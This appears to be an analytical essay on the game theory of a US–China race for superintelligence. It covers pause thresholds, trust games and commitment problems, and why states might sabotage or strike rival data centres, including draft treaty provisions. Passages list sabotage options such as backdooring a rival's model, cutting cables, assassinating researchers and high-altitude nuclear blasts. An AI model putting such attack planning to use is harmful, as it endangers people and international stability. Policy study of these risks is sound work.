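For two equal states with W = 1, q = 0.15 and σ = 0.1, R is 0.5 and B is 1.5. The cooperation threshold is (1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59, and the unilateral threshold is (0.85/0.15) × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86. The states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.59, a trust game when C is between 1.59 and 8.86, and a game where pausing is always best when C is above 8.86.

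Both thresholds fall as defeat becomes less frightening.

| W | Mutual pausing becomes stable at | Pausing becomes best regardless at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 |
| 0.7 | C = 0.81 | C = 5.91 |
| 0.3 | any C from zero up | C = 1.96 |
| 0.2 | any C from zero up | C = 0.97 |

If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would preserve the loser's independence, and W is about 0.3, two equal rivals could sustain a pause without much fear of losing control. Even if the loser loses everything, a government that rates an uncontrolled AI at −9 should pause on its own. So a state can become more willing to pause either because it fears losing control of AI more or because it fears its rival's dominance less.

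The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. The 15% risk is only a rough judgement, based on the survey by Grace and colleagues and an earlier one with a 31% estimate for the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Doubling q to 30% lowers the cooperation threshold to 0.58 but raises the unilateral threshold to 21.3. The unilateral threshold rises because extra risk automatically brings extra speed in the model. A government that discovered its crash programme was more dangerous than it had thought would not go any faster. If the risk doubles while the speed advantage stays the same, both thresholds fall, to 0.29 and 3.06.

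*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. For equal rivals with a W of 1, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16. The paper takes this as evidence that doubt about the technology encourages restraint. In the formula, though, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always succeeds. A higher σ therefore means that luck matters more and racing helps less. A state that races against a pausing rival now has a 68% chance of winning instead of 82%. That is also a good reason to pause, but doubt about whether superintelligence is possible would need a different model.

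### When one side is ahead

A lead changes which state has to be persuaded. With a gap of 0.2 and a σ of 0.1, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states race or both pause. The following thresholds assume a W of 1.

| Lead | Leader pauses if laggard does | Leader pauses regardless | Laggard pauses if leader does | Laggard pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 |
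| 0.1 | C = 0.39 | C = 4.31 | C = 2.79 | C = 13.42 |
| 0.2 | any C from zero up | C = 1.35 | C = 3.56 | C = 16.38 |

At a lead of 0.2, if the laggard pauses, racing would raise the leader's chance of victory only from 88% to 97%, which is hardly worth a 15% risk of disaster. If the leader pauses, racing would raise the laggard's chance from 12% to 38%, so the laggard becomes the obstacle to restraint.

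*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* groups the possible results into four strategic "worlds". At a lead of 0.2, both states race if C is below 1.35 (*Preemption*). If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it (*Subversion*). Above 3.56, both pause (*Safe Harmony*). The fourth world, *Trust*, is the trust game, and it does not exist at this lead. Whenever C is high enough for the laggard to be willing to join a pause, the leader would pause in any case, so the laggard need not worry about the leader's intentions. With a σ of 0.1, the trust game disappears once the lead exceeds about 0.13, whatever the value of W.

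A lead thus raises the C needed for a joint pause but makes the pause more stable. Equal rivals can sustain a pause once C reaches 1.59, but suspicion could destroy it until C reaches 8.86. When one side has a lead of 0.2, C must be at least 3.56, but above that the pause is the only stable outcome. A smaller prize also makes the laggard more willing to pause. If W is 0.2, both sides pause at any C, including zero, even with this lead.

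However, the laggard's reluctance to pause depends on what "pausing" means. In the model, two states that pause still finish the race, but slowly and safely, and the laggard has an 88% chance of losing it. If both states instead agreed that nobody would build superintelligence, the laggard would keep its independence.

Suppose such an agreement is worth 0.5 to each state, with all other payoffs unchanged and W still at 1. Racing against a pausing leader would give the laggard at most 0.32, so it would accept the agreement at any C. The leader would accept only if C were at least 2.23, because it would be giving up a likely victory. The leader is now the obstacle, rather than the laggard. A laggard has good reason to distrust a safety pause that preserves the leader's advantage and to welcome a prohibition, while a leader may feel the opposite.

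### How much trust a pause needs

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race for superintelligence is already a trust game. It starts from a premise held by those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is complete, and an uncontrolled system could overpower the state that built it. Even if the system stays under control, the few people who command it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature. These dangers make victory worth much less than mutual restraint.

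Katzke and Futerman assign a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to mutual racing, and 0 to restraint while the rival races. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the order clear.) A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability t expects 10t from restraint and 2t + (1 − t) from racing, so restraint is better if t is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they say that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

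The low figure comes from the large gap between 10 and 1, which are illustrative values. Under the payoffs in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state needs much more confidence that its rival will pause when the catastrophe is only moderately bad. For equal rivals with a W of 1, it must be at least 79% sure if C is 2, 20% if C is 5, and 3% if C is 8. At a C of 2, pausing together is only slightly better than racing alone, so a small chance of betrayal is enough to make pausing the worse choice. Inspections that left each side 50% sure that the other would pause would be enough at a C of 5 but not at a C of 2.

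*The Manhattan Trap* also shows why a state might not pause at all. In its example, the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own project if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. It considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad. If it wants only to survive, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But if it thought loss of control more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance, and expected China to keep control, it would do better to hold back. The fact that both outcomes threaten a state's survival is therefore not enough to create a trust game, since the state may still consider one of them worse or more likely.

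*The Manhattan Trap* also bases part of its case for restraint on the danger that a rival will attack. A state that thought its project was safe from attack, and trusted its own engineers and institutions, would value racing alone more highly than Katzke and Futerman do. Such a state would find their argument persuasive only if the danger of losing control were large enough by itself to justify restraint.

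Whether cheating is worthwhile also depends on how quickly the other side detects it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement that one side might break, with keeping the agreement valued at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. Suppose that winning is worth 2 and losing is worth 0. If the other side notices a violation at once, the cheat has about a 50% chance of winning the race that follows. Its expected payoff is then at most 1, so cheating is never better than keeping the agreement. If late discovery raises the cheat's chance of winning to 80%, its expected payoff is 1.6 times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and cheating is better whenever the risk of catastrophe is below 37.5%. Quick detection can therefore deter cheating even by governments that aren't very afraid of losing control.

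### The RAND model

Researchers at RAND reach a similar tipping point with fewer variables. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two equal countries choose between "baseline" and "accelerated" development. Baseline development is not a pause, since in this model one country or the other always ends up building AGI. Let x be the chance that a country on the baseline path beats one that accelerates. The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

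(0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second)

is greater than a shared cost that both suffer when either accelerates. Otherwise they face a trust game, which the paper calls a coordination game.

If coming first is worth 1, coming second is worth 0, and a country that accelerates alone has an 82% chance of winning, then x is 0.18 and the tipping point is a shared cost of 0.32. This matches *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* exactly. At a C of 1.59, racing alone has an expected loss of 0.32, because the racer wins 82% of the time and loses control in 15% of those wins, which drops its payoff from 1 to −1.59.

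The two models give different results for a state whose rival is already racing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer the full shared harm as soon as either accelerates. A country that holds back alone gives up its chance of coming first without avoiding any of the harm, so it will accelerate if it expects its rival to, however large the harm is. In the other model, a careful state can still win, and its victory prevents the catastrophe. This is the only reason for a state to pause alone when C is above 8.86.

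The RAND assumption seems more realistic here, because even if a careful state builds superintelligence first, a reckless rival can still build an uncontrolled one later unless the winner uses its advantage to stop the rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that a loser might continue and that this would change the calculation. It would therefore be unwise to count on a fearful state pausing alone. The more dependable result is that a large shared loss can support a pause by both states.

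Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. In ordinary repeated games, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who cheats. AGI complicates this because it ends the game, leaving no later round in which to punish the winner. In the RAND version, each round has some chance of producing AGI, and otherwise both countries earn an interim return on the AI they have built so far. If each country has to stick with one strategy throughout, restraint is stable when

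((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x) × (first − second) − shared cost]

is less than the extra interim return from staying on the baseline path, where p is the chance that a round passes without AGI.

With the numbers above and a shared cost of 0.1, the expression in square brackets is 0.22, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development needs to earn only 0.024 more per round than acceleration to make restraint stable. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 0.22 more. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far away. But it is harder if faster development earns more in the meantime, through better products or stronger armed forces.

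The threat of permanent retaliation helps in a similar way. Both countries start on the baseline path and accelerate forever if either one cheats. When AGI is unlikely in any one round, this threat sustains restraint as long as the countries do better per round when both are cautious than when both accelerate. The threat becomes less effective as AGI approaches, since a country that cheats may win before the other can respond.

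### What a simple model leaves out

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models states that choose once, at the same time. Real governments can pause for a year, watch their rival and change their minds. The paper predicts that a state would pause until further safety work was worth less than the chance to get ahead. A pause that was stable at first could then fail once the remaining safety problems looked small, perhaps before anyone had solved them.

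The model also assumes that states agree about how bad loss of control would be. Suppose two equal rivals both have a W of 1, but one puts C at 10 and the other at 1. The first will always pause and the second will always race, as a desperate laggard would. Even if both governments privately put C at 5, each might race because it thinks the other puts C at 1. Abraham and colleagues make the same simplification and list different perceptions of risk among the factors that could change their results. They also argue that the United States and China need *common knowledge* of the danger, meaning that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

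*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that people are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. Its evidence includes the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures; a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction; and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. This shows growing concern, but people may be more concerned because they think catastrophe is more likely, not because they think it would be worse. The evidence also doesn't measure how a government would weigh an uncontrolled AI against defeat by its rival, which is the comparison the thresholds depend on.

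The model's most serious omission is that a state can race or pause but cannot sabotage or bomb its rival's project. *Demonstrating Restraint* instead models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to show that it would not abuse that advantage, because its rival may otherwise start a preventive war. The option to attack matters most to a laggard with a 12% chance of winning, which might prefer destroying the leader's project to racing or accepting a pause.

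## Why fear of a rival's dominance can lead to preventive war

War destroys things that both sides value, so a leader and a laggard in the race for superintelligence should both be able to gain from a deal that avoids it. The leader could offer trade, territory or a share of the technology if the laggard agrees not to attack the leader's data centres. But the laggard has to accept the deal while it can still fight, and by the time the leader has to honour its side, the laggard may have no way to enforce the deal.

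### Why the leader's promises are not enough

This is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), written long before he wrote about AI, explains how this problem causes wars. In his model, two states divide something worth 1 a year, such as the income from a territory, and one of them is growing stronger. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. A war would settle the division permanently, at a cost of c to the declining state. Both states value later income slightly less, so an income of 1 next year is worth only δ today.

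To keep the peace, the rising state can offer at most the whole of this year's income. Next year it will be stronger, and it will then offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting at the new odds. It can promise to be more generous than that, but nothing will make it keep the promise. The declining state therefore attacks this year if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose that δ is 0.9, which makes the territory worth 10 over all future years, and that a war costs 2. If the two states are evenly matched today, the declining state can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 from fighting now. If its rival's chance of winning will rise to 80% next year, a war then would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 to the declining state, so the rival will not need to offer it anything. Peace is then worth at most 1, this year's income, and the declining state attacks. If the rival's chance will rise only to 55%,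 peace is worth up to 3.25 and the two sides can make a deal. With these numbers, they can make a deal only if the rival's chance will rise to no more than about 58%, whereas a decisive advantage would raise it close to 100%.

Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He argued that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one round than the two sides gain by not fighting. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites Powell for the point that this can happen even when both sides have complete information. Hotlines and intelligence-sharing can prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding, but they may not prevent this kind, because the side falling behind may already understand its position.

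Superintelligence makes the problem worse in two ways, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the power shift and the type shift. With the power shift, penalties that look heavy now may become trivial. If AI made the United States vastly richer, for example, it could forfeit a sum that is enormous by today's standards with little effect. It might also care less about its reputation, since governments usually keep their word partly because they will need other countries' trust again. The type shift is a change in what a government wants. Beijing might trust the current American president and still worry about the next one, or about how supreme power would change the current one. An aggressive government also has a strong incentive to make the same promises as a peaceful one and wait. Delaney struggles to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining a decisive advantage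 that would bind it afterwards.

The problem is easier to solve if the laggard is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is about to gain one, or that the leader would use it to destroy other states. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that in this case a promise can work without being fully believable, because it only has to make the laggard a little more confident, enough to keep it from attacking. If the laggard expects to catch up in ten years, the promise only has to hold for that long.

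A promise not to build superintelligence is easier to enforce than a promise to use it kindly, because if the leader starts building it and the laggard finds out in time, the laggard can still respond.

### When a strike pays

A government that cannot rely on promises has to compare the cost of an attack with the cost of letting its rival finish. Let L be the loss it expects if the rival's project goes ahead, s the chance that a strike restores the status quo, and K the cost of the strike, including any retaliation. The government gains by attacking if

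s × L > K

On the scale where a safe win is worth 1, L is the value of mutual restraint minus the value of letting the rival continue:

L = V − [(1 − q)(1 − W) − qC]

A state that fears only dominance assumes that its rival will keep control of the AI, so q is 0 and L is V − (1 − W). If the loser of the race gets nothing, W is 1. Mutual restraint is then worth 1 − W/2, or 0.5, so the laggard expects to lose 0.5.

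Now suppose that a strike would lower the laggard's payoff by 0.3, whether or not it works. With an 80% chance of success, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the laggard gains by attacking. With a 20% chance, the expected benefit is only 0.1, so the laggard does better not to attack. The laggard breaks even at a 60% chance, where the expected benefit is 0.3.

The chance could fall that far within a year if the leader moved its AI development into hardened underground data centres or spread its training over many sites, two possibilities that Delaney mentions. The laggard would then gain by attacking this year but lose by waiting until next year to attack, even though its fear of the rival had not changed.

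A laggard whose window is closing also stands to lose by waiting for better information. Suppose it is 80% sure that the rival's project will succeed. By next year it will know for certain, before the project is finished. A strike now has an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.02, which is barely positive. The alternative is to wait a year and attack only if it learns that the project will succeed.

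| Expected gain | Strike still 80% likely to work next year | Strike only 20% likely to work next year |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wait for proof, then decide | 0.08 | 0 |

The laggard should wait if it will still be able to attack later, but it should attack at once if it is about to lose that chance, even though one time in five the project would have failed anyway.

Less costly methods of attack can remain worthwhile for longer. A cyberattack with a 20% chance of success and a cost of 0.05 would still be worthwhile next year, long after a missile strike had stopped making sense. But there is usually a trade-off. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that an attack subtle enough to hide may also do less damage.

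### RAND's four variables

The fullest study of this danger is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025). They asked whether progress towards AGI could tempt states into war, either to deny its advantages to a rival or to keep them for themselves. Clark (2025) quotes the four variables from the final version of the study in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter. These variables correspond fairly closely to the terms of the strike condition.

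The first, which helps to determine L, is the expected shift in the balance of power. Burdette and Demelash find that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Slow diffusion lowers the risk, because a laggard may feel it has time to catch up if armies and companies take many years to make good use of AGI.

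The second variable, s, is how well different preventive strategies would work, and the third, K, is what they would cost. As a remedy, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever wins the race.

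Resilient data centres should discourage an attack once they are built. During construction, however, they create the kind of closing window described above, because a rival can see that an attack will soon be less likely to succeed. It is therefore safest for a government to build them early, before its rival is frightened enough to consider attacking.

The fourth variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash use "conflict" to mean either war or excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger. This belief also affects L, through W. A country has little to gain from a preventive war if it expects a more powerful neighbour to leave it alone. It would also be much less alarmed by the same lead if a trusted ally held it.

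Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same two conclusions.

The second conclusion makes sense because the winner has something to lose too, even though the laggard is in the more desperate position. If a safe win is worth 1 and a return to parity is worth 0.5, a winner whose rival catches up loses 0.5, as much as the laggard loses in the example above. The winner can also use its AI to plan a better strike and defend against retaliation, which raises s and lowers K. And it no longer has to guess whether the technology works. A laggard that hopes to catch up later should therefore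 consider that the winner may use force to stop it.

### How a visible lead could provoke an attack

Amadori and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). They assume that no international agreement prevents dangerous development and that the leader's advantage keeps widening once AI automates AI research. Under these assumptions, every strategically important capability depends on how good each country's best AI is at that research, so a country that is behind cannot expect a lucky breakthrough in another field to save it.

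A race like this can end in three ways: one superpower achieves permanent dominance, the leading project escapes control, or a laggard attacks before either can happen. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the laggard is likely to attack if AI progress is easy to predict or if the leader fails to hide how far it has got, because the laggard will then at some point see clearly that it is going to lose and has "one last chance" to prevent this.

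Predictability is dangerous in this model because it removes the laggard's hope that its rival will fail. Under the strike condition, a government that gives its rival's project a 50% chance of success expects to lose 0.25 if it doesn't strike, so a strike that would itself lose it 0.3 can never be worthwhile. If the rival's progress becomes regular enough to raise the chance of success to 100%, the same strike is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 60% chance of working.

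Sarah Kreps draws nearly the opposite lesson in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She also thinks a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Both arguments can be right, depending on what transparency reveals. It would reassure a laggard that overestimates the leader but alarm one that underestimates it. Hiding a project is also risky, because a government that can't see what its rival is doing may assume the worst.

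Delaney puts rough numbers on a similar chain of events, in order to judge whether threats of sabotage would really slow down an American bid for superintelligence. The chain has three steps:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
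3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that the threat works as its supporters hope. The same figures imply a 42% chance that China launches attacks that cause a serious delay, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. That last outcome is the dangerous one, although it need not lead to war, since the United States might continue building in better-protected places.

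These figures are much higher than Burdette and Demelash's "low" probability would suggest, but Delaney counts any attack that causes enough delay. The attacks range from hacking a training run or hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, through assassinating researchers, to missile strikes and nuclear detonations, and he thinks each is much less likely than the one before. Most of the 42% is therefore probably sabotage short of war.

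The three steps also affect each other. If China expects the United States to retaliate strongly, it is less likely to attack. If the United States expects an attack and expects to give way, its best policy may be not to race, or at least not to be seen racing. Delaney presents his estimates as personal judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points would increase the final figure from 25% to 39%, and lowering each by ten would reduce it to 15%.

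### Why a laggard might hold back

According to Mueller, the AI race can cause a war only if it gives some leader a motive to use force and deterrence then fails. Most writing on AI and war concentrates on the motive, but wars between states are rare even though there have always been plenty of hostile governments.

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as running computers. Mueller adds that the American AI industry is so large that nobody could cripple it with a few small strikes. An attacker would have to launch a major assault, the kind most likely to provoke a nuclear response.

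The strike condition shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the laggard values nuclear war at −1, which is 1.5 below mutual restraint. With an 80% chance of stopping the project, it would accept up to a 27% risk that its attack ended in nuclear war. If it values nuclear war at −5, it would accept at most about 7%. A government could therefore be terrified of nuclear war and still run a real risk of one. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States did so. They think a state might do the same to prevent a rival's decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves.

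Nuclear weapons also reduce what the laggard stands to lose. If Fearon is right that they would preserve its independence, and W is about 0.3, mutual restraint is worth 0.85 and losing the race is worth 0.7, so the expected loss is 0.15 instead of 0.5. A strike that lowered the laggard's payoff by 0.3 would then leave it worse off than not striking, even if the strike were certain to work.

Threats of a smaller, matching response would do less to deter an attack. Mueller compares a state that is losing the AI race to a chess player who is glad to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If China destroyed American data centres and the United States destroyed Chinese ones in return, China might consider the exchange a success. The United States would have to threaten something other than China's AI industry, and China might doubt that it would escalate over a hacked training run.

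Another restraint is that many leaders don't believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. In the first example above, where a strike costs 0.3 and has an 80% chance of working, a government would have to be more than 75% sure of its rival's success for an attack to be worthwhile, and few governments would be that sure about a technology nobody has built.

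This protection could disappear quickly. The evidence most likely to convince a sceptical government is a rival's AI visibly speeding up its own development, and by then there may be little time left to attack. A government that had ignored the danger for years would have to decide quickly whether to attack, with few plans and little experience. Or it might be convinced too late to attack at all. Delaney also allows for this possibility, since American superintelligence might take Beijing by surprise if Chinese researchers bet on a different approach to AI.

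A country that is behind may also hope to catch up. Mueller suggests that China's leaders could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting that China would be better at using it. They might also doubt that Washington could control and exploit a system owned by a private company. A government with this strategy would want to spy on American laboratories rather than bomb them, because it couldn't steal a model it had destroyed.

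How much this would reassure China depends on its supply of chips. As Delaney points out, a country with far less computing power might not be able to compete even if it had a copy of the leader's best model. It could not run as many copies, so it would get less research done and the leader would pull ahead again. If the leader also improved its security, theft and sabotage would both get harder, and the laggard would lose its hope of catching up as well as its chance to attack.

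Finally, the strike might not work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Delaney describes how a leader could exploit the lack of a threshold by adding computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

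Delaney is less sure that strikes would fail, because computing power is currently concentrated in few places. China might also plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its own AI for military work. At the extreme, a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage power grids and electronics across the United States and set AI development back by years. This method is the most likely to work, but it is also the most likely to start a nuclear war. Methods whose consequences a government could accept might only delay its rival, and the government would then face the same decision again.

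These restraints weaken if a war has already begun for some other reason. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn violent. Once Chinese and American forces were fighting, an attack on data centres would add much less to the danger than in peacetime. In terms of the strike condition, the two countries would already have incurred part of K. Delaney similarly observes that such attacks would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already at war over Taiwan.

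### What leaders believe

Every term in the strike condition is a leader's estimate, so in Mueller's view leaders' beliefs about AI matter more to deterrence than the facts. A government that thinks its rival will soon be able to launch a disarming first strike has a motive to attack, even if such a strike is technically impossible, while one that dismisses a real threat will stay peaceful. Mueller compares a desperate state that has fallen behind to Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war because the alternative seemed worse.

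*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides a little experimental support for this. It reports on a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Participants who believed that AGI would give an advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the government's normal procedures. An aggressive response in an exercise needn't mean an attack, and the participants didn't have to live with the consequences. Still, people who faced the same scenario differed in how quickly they wanted to act because they held different beliefs about the technology.

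AI is also unusually easy to misjudge. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead. They might even go to war, each expecting to win, which is another cause of war that Fearon identified in 1995.

A government may also misread who is behind a project. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If the Chinese government still thinks this way, it could see a private company's announcement that it is close to superintelligence as an American bid for dominance, whatever the US government intended.

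Clark sees an uncomfortable choice for people who advise governments on AI. Persuading leaders that AI will transform the balance of power also gives them a reason to attack a rival, but keeping quiet may leave them unprepared for a real danger. Clark reports that most people's first instinct is to favour telling leaders, but he does not think this settles the matter.

Mueller himself advises only that a country leading the race, with an insecure rival, avoid overselling the military and coercive power of AGI. He doubts that the US government could do much to follow this advice, since AI companies are heard far more on the subject and need to promise spectacular results to attract investors.

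## When fear of a reckless rival leads to a strike

Fear of losing control can lead a government to attack a rival even if it has no quarrel with that rival's strength. If it believes that an AI system in a foreign data centre may kill its entire population, it has a very strong reason to destroy the data centre.

### Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the best-known case for force in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), a TIME article. He expected a superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody built one soon, and thought learning to build one safely could take thirty years or more. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement assembled the chips for such a run, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue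 datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, because preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear war.

Vice covered the article under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky answers this kind of criticism in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first and says that a conventional missile could destroy a data centre, so any nuclear attack would come from the other side in retaliation. He gives the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he argues, the United States and China should threaten to destroy the site unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he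 would go ahead despite the risk.

Yudkowsky also wants the threat to be blunt. He cites a historical account that says Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings as a sign that it would not fight. A government that understands exactly what would bring an attack can avoid doing it, and Yudkowsky hopes that nobody would ever need to carry out the threat.

The argument depends heavily on how likely ruin is. One reader of the 2023 article, who put the risk at about 1%, commented that almost everyone would find the proposals deranged at that level, but that everyone would support them if the risk were 50% or more.

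### Force as a last resort in draft treaties

Later proposals put the idea into draft treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that military force may be necessary if a country insists on building superintelligence. The supplement also includes a model treaty, with enforcement covered in Article XII.

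*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest version. Its draft agreement prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. It also restricts research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train and subjects large clusters of chips to inspection.

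Article XII of this draft allows any member state to take "Protective Actions" against members or outsiders when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These include hacking, seizing chips and bombing the hardware. Except in emergencies, the state must first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these rules.

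A member that leaves the agreement remains a legitimate target. It must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that year.

The draft justifies all this as self-defence and calls it "pre-emptive", although most of it would be preventive. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) nonetheless presents the agreement as a way to avoid war. States that understand the danger may attack reckless projects whether or not a treaty permits it. The agreement therefore gives them inspections and a procedure for settling disputes, and it limits the force they may use if these fail. A state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for the accuser to wait for an answer.

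The procedure is weakest in a dispute between the United States and China, where the danger is greatest. An Executive Council, which would at first consist of those two countries, must approve each surprise inspection by consensus. If the United States suspected a Chinese site, China could block the inspection, and the United States would have to decide from its own intelligence whether to attack. The Council would review the attack afterwards, and the United States would have a vote in that review. The procedure could work reasonably well against a third country that both powers feared.

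### What an attack might fail to achieve

An attack on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, and a sincere disagreement about AI makes this more likely. A government that thinks its project is safe will see the strike as an unprovoked attack on its most valuable industry. It may also suspect that the attacker is using talk of extinction as an excuse to keep it weak. Another objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's article was the danger of "GPU imperialism", named after the chips used to train AI. Article XII's ban on seizing territory is meant to prevent such abuse, but a powerful state could cripple a rival's economy without taking any land.

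In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that even a successful attack may only delay the project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and go back to the last good copy. Malicious code that destroys chips would have to spread through many kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and operators could turn off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis has also taken part in exercises in which players acting as the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides, but in his experience they never stopped AI development, even when they included missile strikes. He calls these games a limited sample.

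The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can set up a more stable arrangement with inspections. That would be a real gain, but if making superintelligence safe takes decades, as Yudkowsky and Scher and colleagues think it may, an attack that delays the project by six months achieves very little unless an agreement follows. A government disappointed by the result might then turn to broader attacks, with a greater risk of war.

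The threat of attack could also drive projects into hiding, though this would be difficult at present. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres give off so much heat that they cannot easily be put underground. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most are in enormous sites that use a lot of power, and investigators could find many of the rest through sales records.

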